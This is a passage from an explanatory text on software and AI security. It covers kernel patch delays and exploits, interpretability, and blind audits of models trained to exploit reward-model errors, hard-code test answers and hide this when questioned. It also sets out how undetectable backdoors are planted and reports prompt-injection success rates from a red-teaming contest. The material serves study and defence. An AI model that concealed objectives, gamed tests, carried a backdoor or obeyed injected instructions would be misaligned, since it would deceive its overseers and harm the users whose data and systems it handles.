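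*N* = *λT*

With two such fixes a month and a delay of six months, a phone has 12 open flaws that anyone can look up. Halving the delay lowers that number as much as halving the rate of fixes. When AI tools double the rate at which people find flaws, the delay has to halve to keep the number the same.

### How long each stage takes

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, found that Linux developers took 25 days on average to fix the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021. Microsoft averaged 83 days across all its products. Both figures predate the surge in AI-generated reports.

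The most detailed recent figures on later stages are for Android. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) traced fixes from the mainline kernel to the branches that Google maintains for phone makers, and then to Google's Pixel phones. *PoCEvolve* (2026) instead measured the time between a fix and the publication of its CVE, for 26,803 CVEs in all kinds of software.

| Stage | Source | Delay |
|---|---|---|
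| Report to fix, Linux | Project Zero | 25 days on average |
| Report to fix, Microsoft | Project Zero | 83 days on average |
| Fix to published CVE, all software | *PoCEvolve* | median 18 days, mean 147 |
| Mainline fix to Google's Android branches | Shehada and Qian | median 21.5 days |
| Mainline fix to Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 | Shehada and Qian | median 181 days |

The 21.5-day median covers only the 201 cases in which the fix had arrived. When Shehada and Qian included the cases still waiting, the median rose to at least 71.4 days. The 181-day median comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone, all of them patched, so the true median may be longer.

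*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fixes often took dozens of days to arrive across Linux distributions, and maintainers overlooked some for more than half a year. No comparable public measurements exist for Windows. On both systems, the last stage, from the offer of an update to the restart, depends on the owner.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

A published fix can help an attacker, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. Shehada and Qian tested how much fixes help AI agents, using 152 Linux CVEs, reported over 33 months, that seemed relevant to Android. For each CVE, agents built on publicly available models received the fix and the source code, but no existing exploit and no web search. The agents had to write an ordinary Android app that triggered the flaw on a virtual phone, and then turn it into an exploit.

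The agents reproduced 38 of the flaws and wrote working exploits for 17. An exploit counted as working if it gained root on a freshly started device with the usual defences on, disabled a further set of access rules called SELinux, and read a protected file. The successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours and $321 in model costs. When the researchers adapted exploits to real Pixel phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

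A delay of 181 days is about 300 times as long as 14.3 hours. This comparison somewhat understates the attacker's time, because the 14.3 hours exclude failed attempts, and nine out of ten candidates never led to an exploit. However, an attacker needs only one success. Seventeen exploitable flaws in 33 months is about one every two months, so if the average delay is also six months, the formula gives about three unpatched flaws at a time. The real number is probably lower for a given phone, since not every flaw affects every model. Still, 64% of the Pixel system images the researchers examined contained at least one studied flaw whose CVE was already public when Google released the image.

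Only 3 of the 17 appeared in Google's monthly Android security bulletins, so a phone maker that chose its fixes from the bulletins alone would have missed the other 14. Merging every stable Linux release would have brought those in without the phone maker having to know which bugs were dangerous. Kernel developers make this argument for taking all the fixes.

### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

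Three Linux flaws that became public within about two weeks in 2026 strained this system. All of them let an ordinary user become root by altering the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory. An attacker could change the cached copy of "su", a program that runs as root, without changing the file on disk.

| | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag | Fragnesia |
|---|---|---|---|
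| Private report | March 23 | April 30 | apparently none |
| Fix first public | April 1 | May 5, for one of two flaws | May 13, as a proposal |
| Exploit public | April 29 | May 7 | May 13 |

The Copy Fail dates come from UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). A developer introduced the flaw in 2017 while making the kernel's encryption interface faster. The mainline fix took nine days. The exploit appeared four weeks later, and that day Sam James of the Gentoo distribution warned that every supported series older than 6.18 was still vulnerable. FOSS Force (2026) later listed fixes for series as far back as 5.10. Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities* reports that nobody had warned the distributions through linux-distros, their private mailing list. They therefore had to prepare updates while attackers had a working exploit. CISA added Copy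 Fail to the KEV catalogue in May.

Copy Fail led the researcher Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar flaws, and he found the two that make up Dirty Frag. Kim agreed to an embargo, which meant keeping them secret until May 12 so that distributions could have updates ready when the details came out. On May 7, a developer called SiCk published an exploit for one of the flaws, and Kim then released his account early at the distributions' request.

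SiCk had not known about the embargo. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), he describes reading the fix in the public networking source after Spengler had publicly pointed out that it resembled Copy Fail. The exploit appeared two days after the date of the fix. SiCk told iTnews, in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, that he had not used AI to find the flaw. The Record's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had patches by May 8, while Debian, SUSE, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a few attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

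Fragnesia is a stronger objection to the idea that kernel repairs are local. Kim concluded that the Dirty Frag fix of May 5 had activated Fragnesia, which would make the flaw about nine days old. The finders' page instead listed every version affected by Dirty Frag as affected by Fragnesia too, and Jan Schaumann asked on the oss-security mailing list which account was right. Under either account, people who had just installed the Dirty Frag fix needed another one.

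The cause was a design that saved time in several places. The kernel could pass a page of a cached file to its network code without copying it, and the encryption code could write its result over its input. When both happened, the result overwrote the cached file. Developers could block one path to this combination and leave others open. By May 21 there was one patch for Fragnesia and another for four other public variants. A colleague of Solar Designer, who runs the mailing list, had found one of those four with Claude Opus 4.6. Kim (2026), in *Linux kernel*, expected more variants for as long as the encryption code could overwrite its input, and recommended that administrators keep the affected modules disabled.

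Each repair changed identifiable code, and developers could test it against every known exploit, but not against variants nobody had found. Installing the fix does not undo an earlier attack. According to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*, administrators who disabled the faulty modules also had to clear the page cache, in case someone had already altered a program there.

### Whether secrecy still helps

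An embargo works if nobody outside it finds the flaw before it ends. On Linux that was always uncertain, because the fix may be public by then. Outsiders may overlook the fix mainly because it isn't labeled as a security fix and is one of more than 200 changes a day. Language models can now read all of those changes, at a price that Shehada and Qian considered high but feasible.

Duplicate discoveries weaken embargoes further. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation told other developers that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw that a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop working on such flaws in secret. Greg Dahlman, another developer, objected that models had made flaws easier to find without making them equally easier to fix, and that shorter embargoes would not change that. If attackers already know of a flaw, secrecy mainly hinders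 the people who could help fix it, but publishing the flaw does not give distributions more staff.

On May 6, the day before the Dirty Frag exploit appeared, Torvalds proposed treating AI-found bugs as public. The rule entered the Linux 7.1 documentation that month. Under it, reporters should mention that they have a reproducer but send it only to maintainers who ask. Withholding the reproducer probably stops casual misuse, but it gives little protection against someone who can have an agent build an exploit overnight.

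A later incident supports the developers' reasoning. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, sent several unfixed kernel vulnerabilities to the public mailing list, apparently by mistake. Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* notes that someone else had reported one of them to the developers the week before.

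### When the update is the fault

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike's Falcon software includes a driver that runs in the Windows kernel and reads data files describing suspicious behaviour. One type of rule in these files had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the driver never tried to read the missing value. The July 19 update contained the first rule that needed it, and the driver crashed Windows by reading past the end of the list.

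The mistake resembles the one in the webcam driver, but it caused crashes without an attacker. It would have crashed only the program itself in ordinary software, but in kernel mode it crashed the whole machine. The driver loaded at startup, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Someone had to delete the file by hand on many of them.

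Sending the same file to everyone spreads a bad repair as widely as a good one. CrowdStrike had tested the driver and released new versions of it in stages, but it sent these data files to all customers at once to respond quickly to new attacks. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, perhaps 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99% would have gone an extra hour without the new rule, which matters little unless an attack is already spreading.

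CrowdStrike added the missing check and began to release such files in stages. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to roll out updates gradually. In June 2025 it announced a preview of a system that lets these companies' products run in user mode, where a similar mistake should not crash the kernel. Microsoft did not ban their kernel drivers, so how much code leaves the trusted computing base depends on how many companies move their products to user mode.

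### What European law requires

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to send a first warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. They must also inform affected users and report severe security incidents on a similar timetable. The duties cover products already on the market, so they apply to Microsoft, phone makers and companies that sell Linux distributions in the EU.

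Volunteers like Ravi, who contribute to software that others are responsible for, have no such duty. The law places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but authorities cannot fine them.

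The reporting duty begins only when a manufacturer learns of an attack. The flaws OpenAI's audit found would not trigger it unless someone exploited them, and a six-month delay in getting a fix to a phone would not trigger it either. The law's requirement that manufacturers deal with vulnerabilities without delay does not apply until December 2027.

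## What can be learned by reading a neural network

A reviewer of a kernel patch compares what the code does with what it is meant to do. People can do the same for the software around a language model, but not for its weights.

### Code, data and weights

The training program and the inference software, which runs the finished model, are ordinary code that reviewers can read and fuzzers can test. A missing length check in the inference software would be the same kind of flaw as the one in the webcam driver, and an attacker might use it to take over the server. But nobody can tell from the inference software how the model will answer. The same program will run a model that refuses to write malware and a copy retrained to write it, because only the weights differ.

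The training data is mostly text, so people can search all of it and read any part, but nobody could read it all. Developers train large models on several trillion words, and one person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion. Even someone who finished could not work out the resulting model, because each weight is the sum of small adjustments from a vast number of examples.

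A reviewer can judge whether the length check in the repaired webcam driver does its job, because the names, the surrounding code and Ravi's description of the patch help show what it is for. A weight matrix might contain the number −0.0173 in row 2,051, column 388. That number has no name, comment or author, and nobody can say whether −0.0170 would be more correct.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares understanding a neural network with studying biology. A simple training algorithm produces complex mechanisms, just as the simple principles of evolution have produced intricate organisms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those mechanisms by measuring what happens inside the network and experimenting on it.

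### From neurons to features

A neuron is one of the values that a layer computes, and its activation is the size of that value for a given input. Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so it is hard to understand the network by studying one neuron at a time. Researchers think one reason neurons respond this way is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

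Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts. It can represent them with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. If only one concept occurs at a time, later layers can identify it. But the first neuron has the same activation for the second and third concepts, so someone looking only at that neuron cannot distinguish them.

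A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate such mixtures. It takes the activations *x* of a layer, computes a much longer list of values *a*, and tries to reconstruct *x* from that list:

*a* = *f*(*W*₁*x* + *b*), *x̂* = *W*₂*a*

Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *aᵢ*. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large values in *a*, which pushes most of them to zero. Each value in *a* is called a feature. In the example above, a sparse autoencoder with three features could find the three directions. Researchers then look at the texts for which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas". The label is their interpretation, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that such labels are usually much too coarse.

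### Tracing one answer

Ameisen and colleagues used a related network called a transcoder to see how features interact. A transcoder imitates a calculation that a layer performs, rather than reconstructing the layer's activations as an autoencoder does, so researchers can substitute it for that part of the model. They trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

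They can use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one output. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They analysed the answer roughly as follows.

1. They recorded which features were active. Where the features did not fully reproduce the original calculation, they added an "error node" to make up the difference.
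2. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2.
3. They removed everything that had little influence on the answer. This typically reduces the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the explanation.
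4. They grouped related features by hand. The result showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" existed alongside it.
5. They tested the explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

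The last step is the best evidence, because a wrong diagram would probably not predict the effects of such changes. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The examples they published were ones where the method worked.

Two of the failures matter for security. First, the diagrams leave out how the model decides which earlier words to use, a process called attention. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the diagram showed that a feature marked option B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Second, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malware, and the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Nearly all the nodes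 for the scrambled words were error nodes. Attackers often use strange inputs on purpose, and the method may be least informative for those inputs.

An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. It is like a record of the steps the kernel took when Ana's editor read one file, whereas the source code shows what the kernel will do for any file. A reviewer can tell from the check in the webcam driver what will happen to a request of any length, but the Dallas diagram does not establish how the model would answer a question about Nuremberg and the capital of Bavaria. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for mechanisms that hold across prompts by studying the connections in their substitute model directly. This worked for adding small numbers, but unrelated connections generally made the results harder to interpret than the diagrams.

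### What has improved since

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone draw attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, later published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. Other researchers have trained models in which most weights are zero. The mechanisms in these models are easier to trace, but the restriction makes the models less capable.

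A method from July 2026 is much quicker to read than an attribution graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer *ℓ*, they measured how a small change in the activations *h* at one position affects the last layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

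*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*)

To inspect a new prompt, the researchers multiply the activations in layer *ℓ* by *J*(*ℓ*) and convert the result into a score for each token, as the model does after its last layer. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that such activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. The list can contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed search results that contained hidden instructions, the words on the list suggested that the model had identified the instructions as an attack.

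The researchers also used the lens on two models trained to misbehave. In one, which exploited biases in how its answers were scored, the lens listed "reward" and "bias". In the other, which tended to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick". These words are useful leads, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with both models. An auditor who sees "trick" in an unfamiliar model has to find out whether it refers to a plan, a suspicious input or something harmless, such as a card game.

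A list without alarming words is even weaker evidence. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences after they suppressed the activity that the lens detects. The list might therefore show no sign of harmful behaviour that depends on the remaining activity.

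### Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

Auditors of neural networks can measure their success on planted faults, much as Microsoft tested MDASH on a driver with 21 deliberate flaws. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes such a test. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, which are programs that developers often use to score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to conceal this objective when questioned.

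Four teams who did not know the objective then examined the model. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, as a customer can, and failed. The result suggests that access to the weights and data helps, but only one team lacked that access, so a difference in skill or luck could also explain it. The result also does not show how much of the success came from reading the weights, because the successful teams could search the data as well.

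*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the test many times. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They planted each in Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights, by training it on either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method. With one model for each combination, there were 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

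The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The researchers also gave it tools that read or alter activations, including sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles", language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The average effect of these tools depended on how the behaviour had been planted.

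| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with tools that use activations |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

These tools made almost no difference on average across all 56 models. The best tool had another language model write many unfinished texts for the audited model to continue, and did not use activations. It raised the success rate to 58.0%.

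One reason is that the agent often failed to use what the tools showed. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, where the model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, raising the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16. Two of the prompt-only tools reached 15 out of 16 on the same model.

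MDASH did much better, finding every planted flaw in its test driver. Some of the difference is due to effort, since MDASH is a large system of agents and the auditor in AuditBench was one small model with a limited budget. But AuditBench also had more generous rules, which allowed nine of the ten guesses to be wrong. A kernel auditor can often confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it. In AuditBench, another language model checked the guesses against a description of the planted behaviour. No such description exists for a model whose faults arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour planted by a short period of extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops gradually.

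### Backdoors that no efficient reader could find

Better tools may improve these results, but there are theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

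One version of the backdoor works in any model and uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether the last digits of an application contain a valid signature for the rest, and changes the decision if they do. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered network differs from the original. The proof assumes that the bank can only submit inputs. If it can read the weights, it may find the component that checks signatures.

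The other version remains hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks. One of them first computes features of the form

*φᵢ*(*x*) = cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

where the numbers in *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random. Training sets only the weights *wᵢ*, and the decision depends on whether Σ *wᵢφᵢ*(*x*) is positive or negative. A malicious trainer picks a secret vector *s* and chooses each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ* · *s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an application then shifts every cosine by half a period. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every feature changes sign, and so does the decision.

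The numbers in *gᵢ* look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without *s*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a fast method of telling the two apart would solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no fast solution exists, but nobody has proved it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for random networks with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. In both cases the trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so reviewing the program and the data would not help the bank either.

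This result shows that such backdoors are possible, but it is not evidence that existing models contain them. A trainer has to plant one on purpose, and nothing in the proof suggests that ordinary training would produce one by accident. The proof of the second version also does not extend to large language models, which have many layers and in which nearly all the weights are trained. In practice, a bank that does not trust the company cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting the network, however good its tools become. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them, but checking the training this way is expensive and does not help if the bank also relies on the company to design the training.

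A saboteur could also hide a backdoor in a kernel, but a reviewer who finds a signature check in a webcam driver can ask what it is for and reject the patch if the answer is unconvincing. A reviewer of a neural network cannot reject every unexplained number, because almost all of them are unexplained.

### Proofs about small networks

Some properties of a network can be proved without understanding its mechanisms. The usual one is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the network's decision. For example, a proof might show that the network still recognises a stop sign if every pixel value in the image changes by up to *ε*. There are far too many such images to test, so verifiers calculate with ranges of values instead of individual images.

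Suppose an image has two pixels, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, and each may change by 0.1. A tiny network computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*), *h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*), *d* = *h*₁ − 1.6*h*₂

and reports a stop sign if *d* is positive. Over the permitted range, *h*₁ is at least 0.6 and *h*₂ is at most 0.4. The verifier can conclude only that *d* is at least 0.6 − 1.6 × 0.4 = −0.04, which does not settle the question. It therefore splits the range of *a* in two. For *a* between 0.4 and 0.5, *h*₂ is at most 0.3, so *d* is at least 0.12. For *a* between 0.5 and 0.6, *h*₁ is at least 0.7, so *d* is at least 0.06. Since *d* is positive in both halves, the property holds for every permitted image.

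Large networks may need an enormous number of such splits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on problems with time limits. The best, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The organisers and participants chose the problems to suit a contest, so little can be inferred from the 94% about how many useful properties of real systems are provable.

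The networks differ greatly in size, and a network's place in this table means only that the contest included problems about it.

| Network | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 |
| Image classifiers built like language models (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million |
| Llama 3.3, for comparison (not in the contest) | 70 billion |

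The transformers are the closest to language models in design, but Llama 3.3 is nearly a million times as large. Their designers kept them small to make verification feasible, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One such network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 would not alter its answer.

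A successful proof excludes any backdoor that works within the permitted changes to that input. This is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues' result, because verifiers can run out of time before finding a proof. Among the networks covered by their hidden-backdoor construction, a fast verifier would also have to fail on nearly all those without a backdoor. Otherwise, its successes would distinguish them from the networks with one.

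The verifiers themselves have bugs. In the contest, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. For seL4, a separate program checked every step of the proof. Ladner and colleagues want the contest to require checkable proofs from its tools in the long term.

### The missing specification

Even a verifier fast enough for a large language model would need a precise statement to prove. The seL4 team could write down what each system call should do. Local robustness works as a rough specification for images because a tiny change in brightness should not change how a network classifies a stop sign. It suits text less well because deleting a single word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

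The contest's sentence classifiers show how far people have got. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. To set the problem, researchers generated variations of each question with the same meaning and used a language model to convert each variation into a list of 30 numbers. They found the smallest box containing those points in 30-dimensional space. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

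Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but they do not correspond neatly to meanings. If somebody asks the question in words that nobody generated, the resulting point may lie outside the box. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to a sentence with a different meaning. The proof does not cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers, which is much larger than the classifier.

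A specification for a model that writes answers would have to cover how it behaves. Suppose Ana asks a language model to summarise her files for a colleague without revealing her salary. The kernel's rule about her files refers to users, files and permissions, which the code defines exactly. A rule against revealing her salary would have to cover paraphrases, hints, and figures from which the colleague could work it out. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "revealing" that covers all of these, let alone of "harmful" or "honest". A developer could specify that the exact figure must never appear in the summary, but a few lines of ordinary code can enforce that by searching the text, without a proof about the weights.

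## What can be learned by testing a neural network

Testers can see what a model does with a given input without understanding its weights. Suppose Ana's employer gives her an assistant, a language model that can read her email and files and send messages. A stranger sends her an email containing an instruction to forward her salary records, and the assistant follows it as if Ana had written it. This attack is called prompt injection. Before the assistant handles real mail, testers can send it thousands of such emails and count how often it follows the instructions in them.

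The fuzzer syzkaller tests a kernel in a similar way, but every part of its loop changes when the target is a language model.

| Part of the loop | Linux kernel with syzkaller | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input generator | Builds system calls from written descriptions | People, programs or other models write text |
| Coverage measure | Blocks of code executed | No accepted equivalent |
| Test oracle | Error detectors in the kernel | A person or another model judges the answer |
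| Reproducer | A short program that triggers the same crash | A saved prompt, which may fail only in some runs |

### Inputs, judges and reproducers

Both a language model and the webcam driver have an enormous number of possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 20 tokens, and the driver can receive even more different 100-byte requests. But the length check in the repaired driver treats all overlong requests alike, whereas nobody knows which texts a language model will treat alike. Image networks have the same problem. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that a self-driving network correctly turned left for one picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

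A bigger obstacle is that a language model has no counterpart to KASAN to raise an alarm. When it reveals Ana's salary to a colleague, it produces ordinary fluent text, and the software reports no error. Someone has to read the answer and decide whether it broke a rule. When there are thousands of answers, another language model usually does this.

A judge that is right 99% of the time can still mislead when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 answers reveal the salary. A judge that catches all 20 but also flags 1% of the harmless answers will flag about 120 answers, about 100 of them harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn that automatic judges are open to the same kinds of manipulation as the models they assess, and the researchers checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

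It can be easier to tell whether a test has passed when it checks the assistant's actions rather than its answers. If the assistant works with a simulated mailbox, a few lines of code can check whether it sent the salary file to the stranger. The result is almost as clear as that of checking whether an ordinary user has become root. Success rates for prompt injection are therefore often easier to trust than rates for "harmful" or "dishonest" answers.

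A saved prompt is also less useful than a kernel reproducer. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the stranger's email might succeed in 3 runs out of 100. Testers can fix the random choices to make the failure repeat, and they can shorten the email as syzkaller shortens a sequence of calls. But the shortened email does not lead them to a faulty line of code the way the 65-byte request leads them to the copying function in the webcam driver.

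### Neuron coverage

Ordinary code coverage says almost nothing about a neural network, because the same arithmetic runs for every input. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input could execute 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested, while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead:

coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input / all neurons

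DeepXplore took several networks trained for the same task and altered an image to activate more neurons and to make one network disagree with the others. The disagreement served as the test oracle, so nobody had to label the images. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, on average one per second on a laptop. It could not find a mistake that all the networks shared.

Neuron coverage depends on the threshold the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. At a threshold of 0, four of them count as activated and coverage is 67%, but at 0.75 only one does and coverage is 17%. Measuring which blocks of kernel code a test covers requires no such threshold, because each block either ran or did not.

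They then tested whether higher coverage helps find errors. They took two standard methods of altering images to mislead a network and added a term that also pushed more neurons above the threshold. Using different settings, they generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. For each of 64 combinations, they calculated how coverage related to the share of images that misled the network.

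Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive relationship, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 negative results. In 21 results, the network gave a narrower range of answers when coverage was higher, so the tests exercised less of its behaviour.

Harel-Canada and colleagues caution that they measured only correlation, and that other researchers have also doubted the link between code coverage and defects in ordinary software. They counted successful attacks on images as defects, and these are only one kind of error. Still, the result removes the main reason for using neuron coverage as a target. A likely explanation is that most neurons respond to many unrelated things. A test has to run the webcam driver's copying function to find the flaw in it, but activating a neuron once may have nothing to do with any particular mistake.

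### What has replaced it

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and found only weak links between this kind of coverage and a network's quality. They describe several alternatives:

- **Surprise coverage** measures how far the activations for a test input differ from those for the training data. In one comparison it rose with the share of errors in a test set, while measures based on single neurons did not.
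- **Mutation testing** makes small deliberate changes to a network and checks whether the tests notice them.
- **Uncertainty-based selection** picks inputs for which the network's output is least decided. One study found it better overall than coverage for choosing which inputs people should label first.

Most of this work concerned image recognition. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of older and newer coverage measures on language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so the measures were reacting mainly to unfamiliar text, whether or not the model got it wrong. They were better at showing how varied a set of tests was, doing so in 26 of 33 configurations on one measure of variety and 30 of 33 on another. The models tested are far smaller than the ones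 that run assistants like Ana's.

For large language models, testers generally use lists of situations instead. They write down what the model must not do, have people or programs try to make it do so, which is called red teaming, and report the share of attempts that succeed. The list shows which situations the testers thought of, but there is no known total to compare it with, whereas the blocks of code in a kernel can be counted.

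### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming contest that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 invented situations, such as working as a medical assistant with access to patients' records. An AI judge assessed each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts.

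Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The published success rates are higher because they count user sessions instead of single attempts.

| Type of violation | Attack through the chat | Attack hidden in data the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
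| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden attacks, the kind Ana's assistant would face, succeeded almost five times as often as attacks through the chat. Every model failed repeatedly in every type of situation it faced. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. One attack caused violations in 20% to 60% of the situations, depending on the model, and for most models, ten attacks were enough to cause a violation in nearly all of them. These rates are higher than a typical attacker would achieve, since the organisers had kept only attacks that had already worked. But the results show that different developers' models share weaknesses. So a company that adds a second model to check the first can't assume that the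 two will fail independently.

All these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The contest is better evidence about testing, because a large crowd competing for prizes found violations in every model, which the developers had not prevented.

### Defences that work until someone studies them

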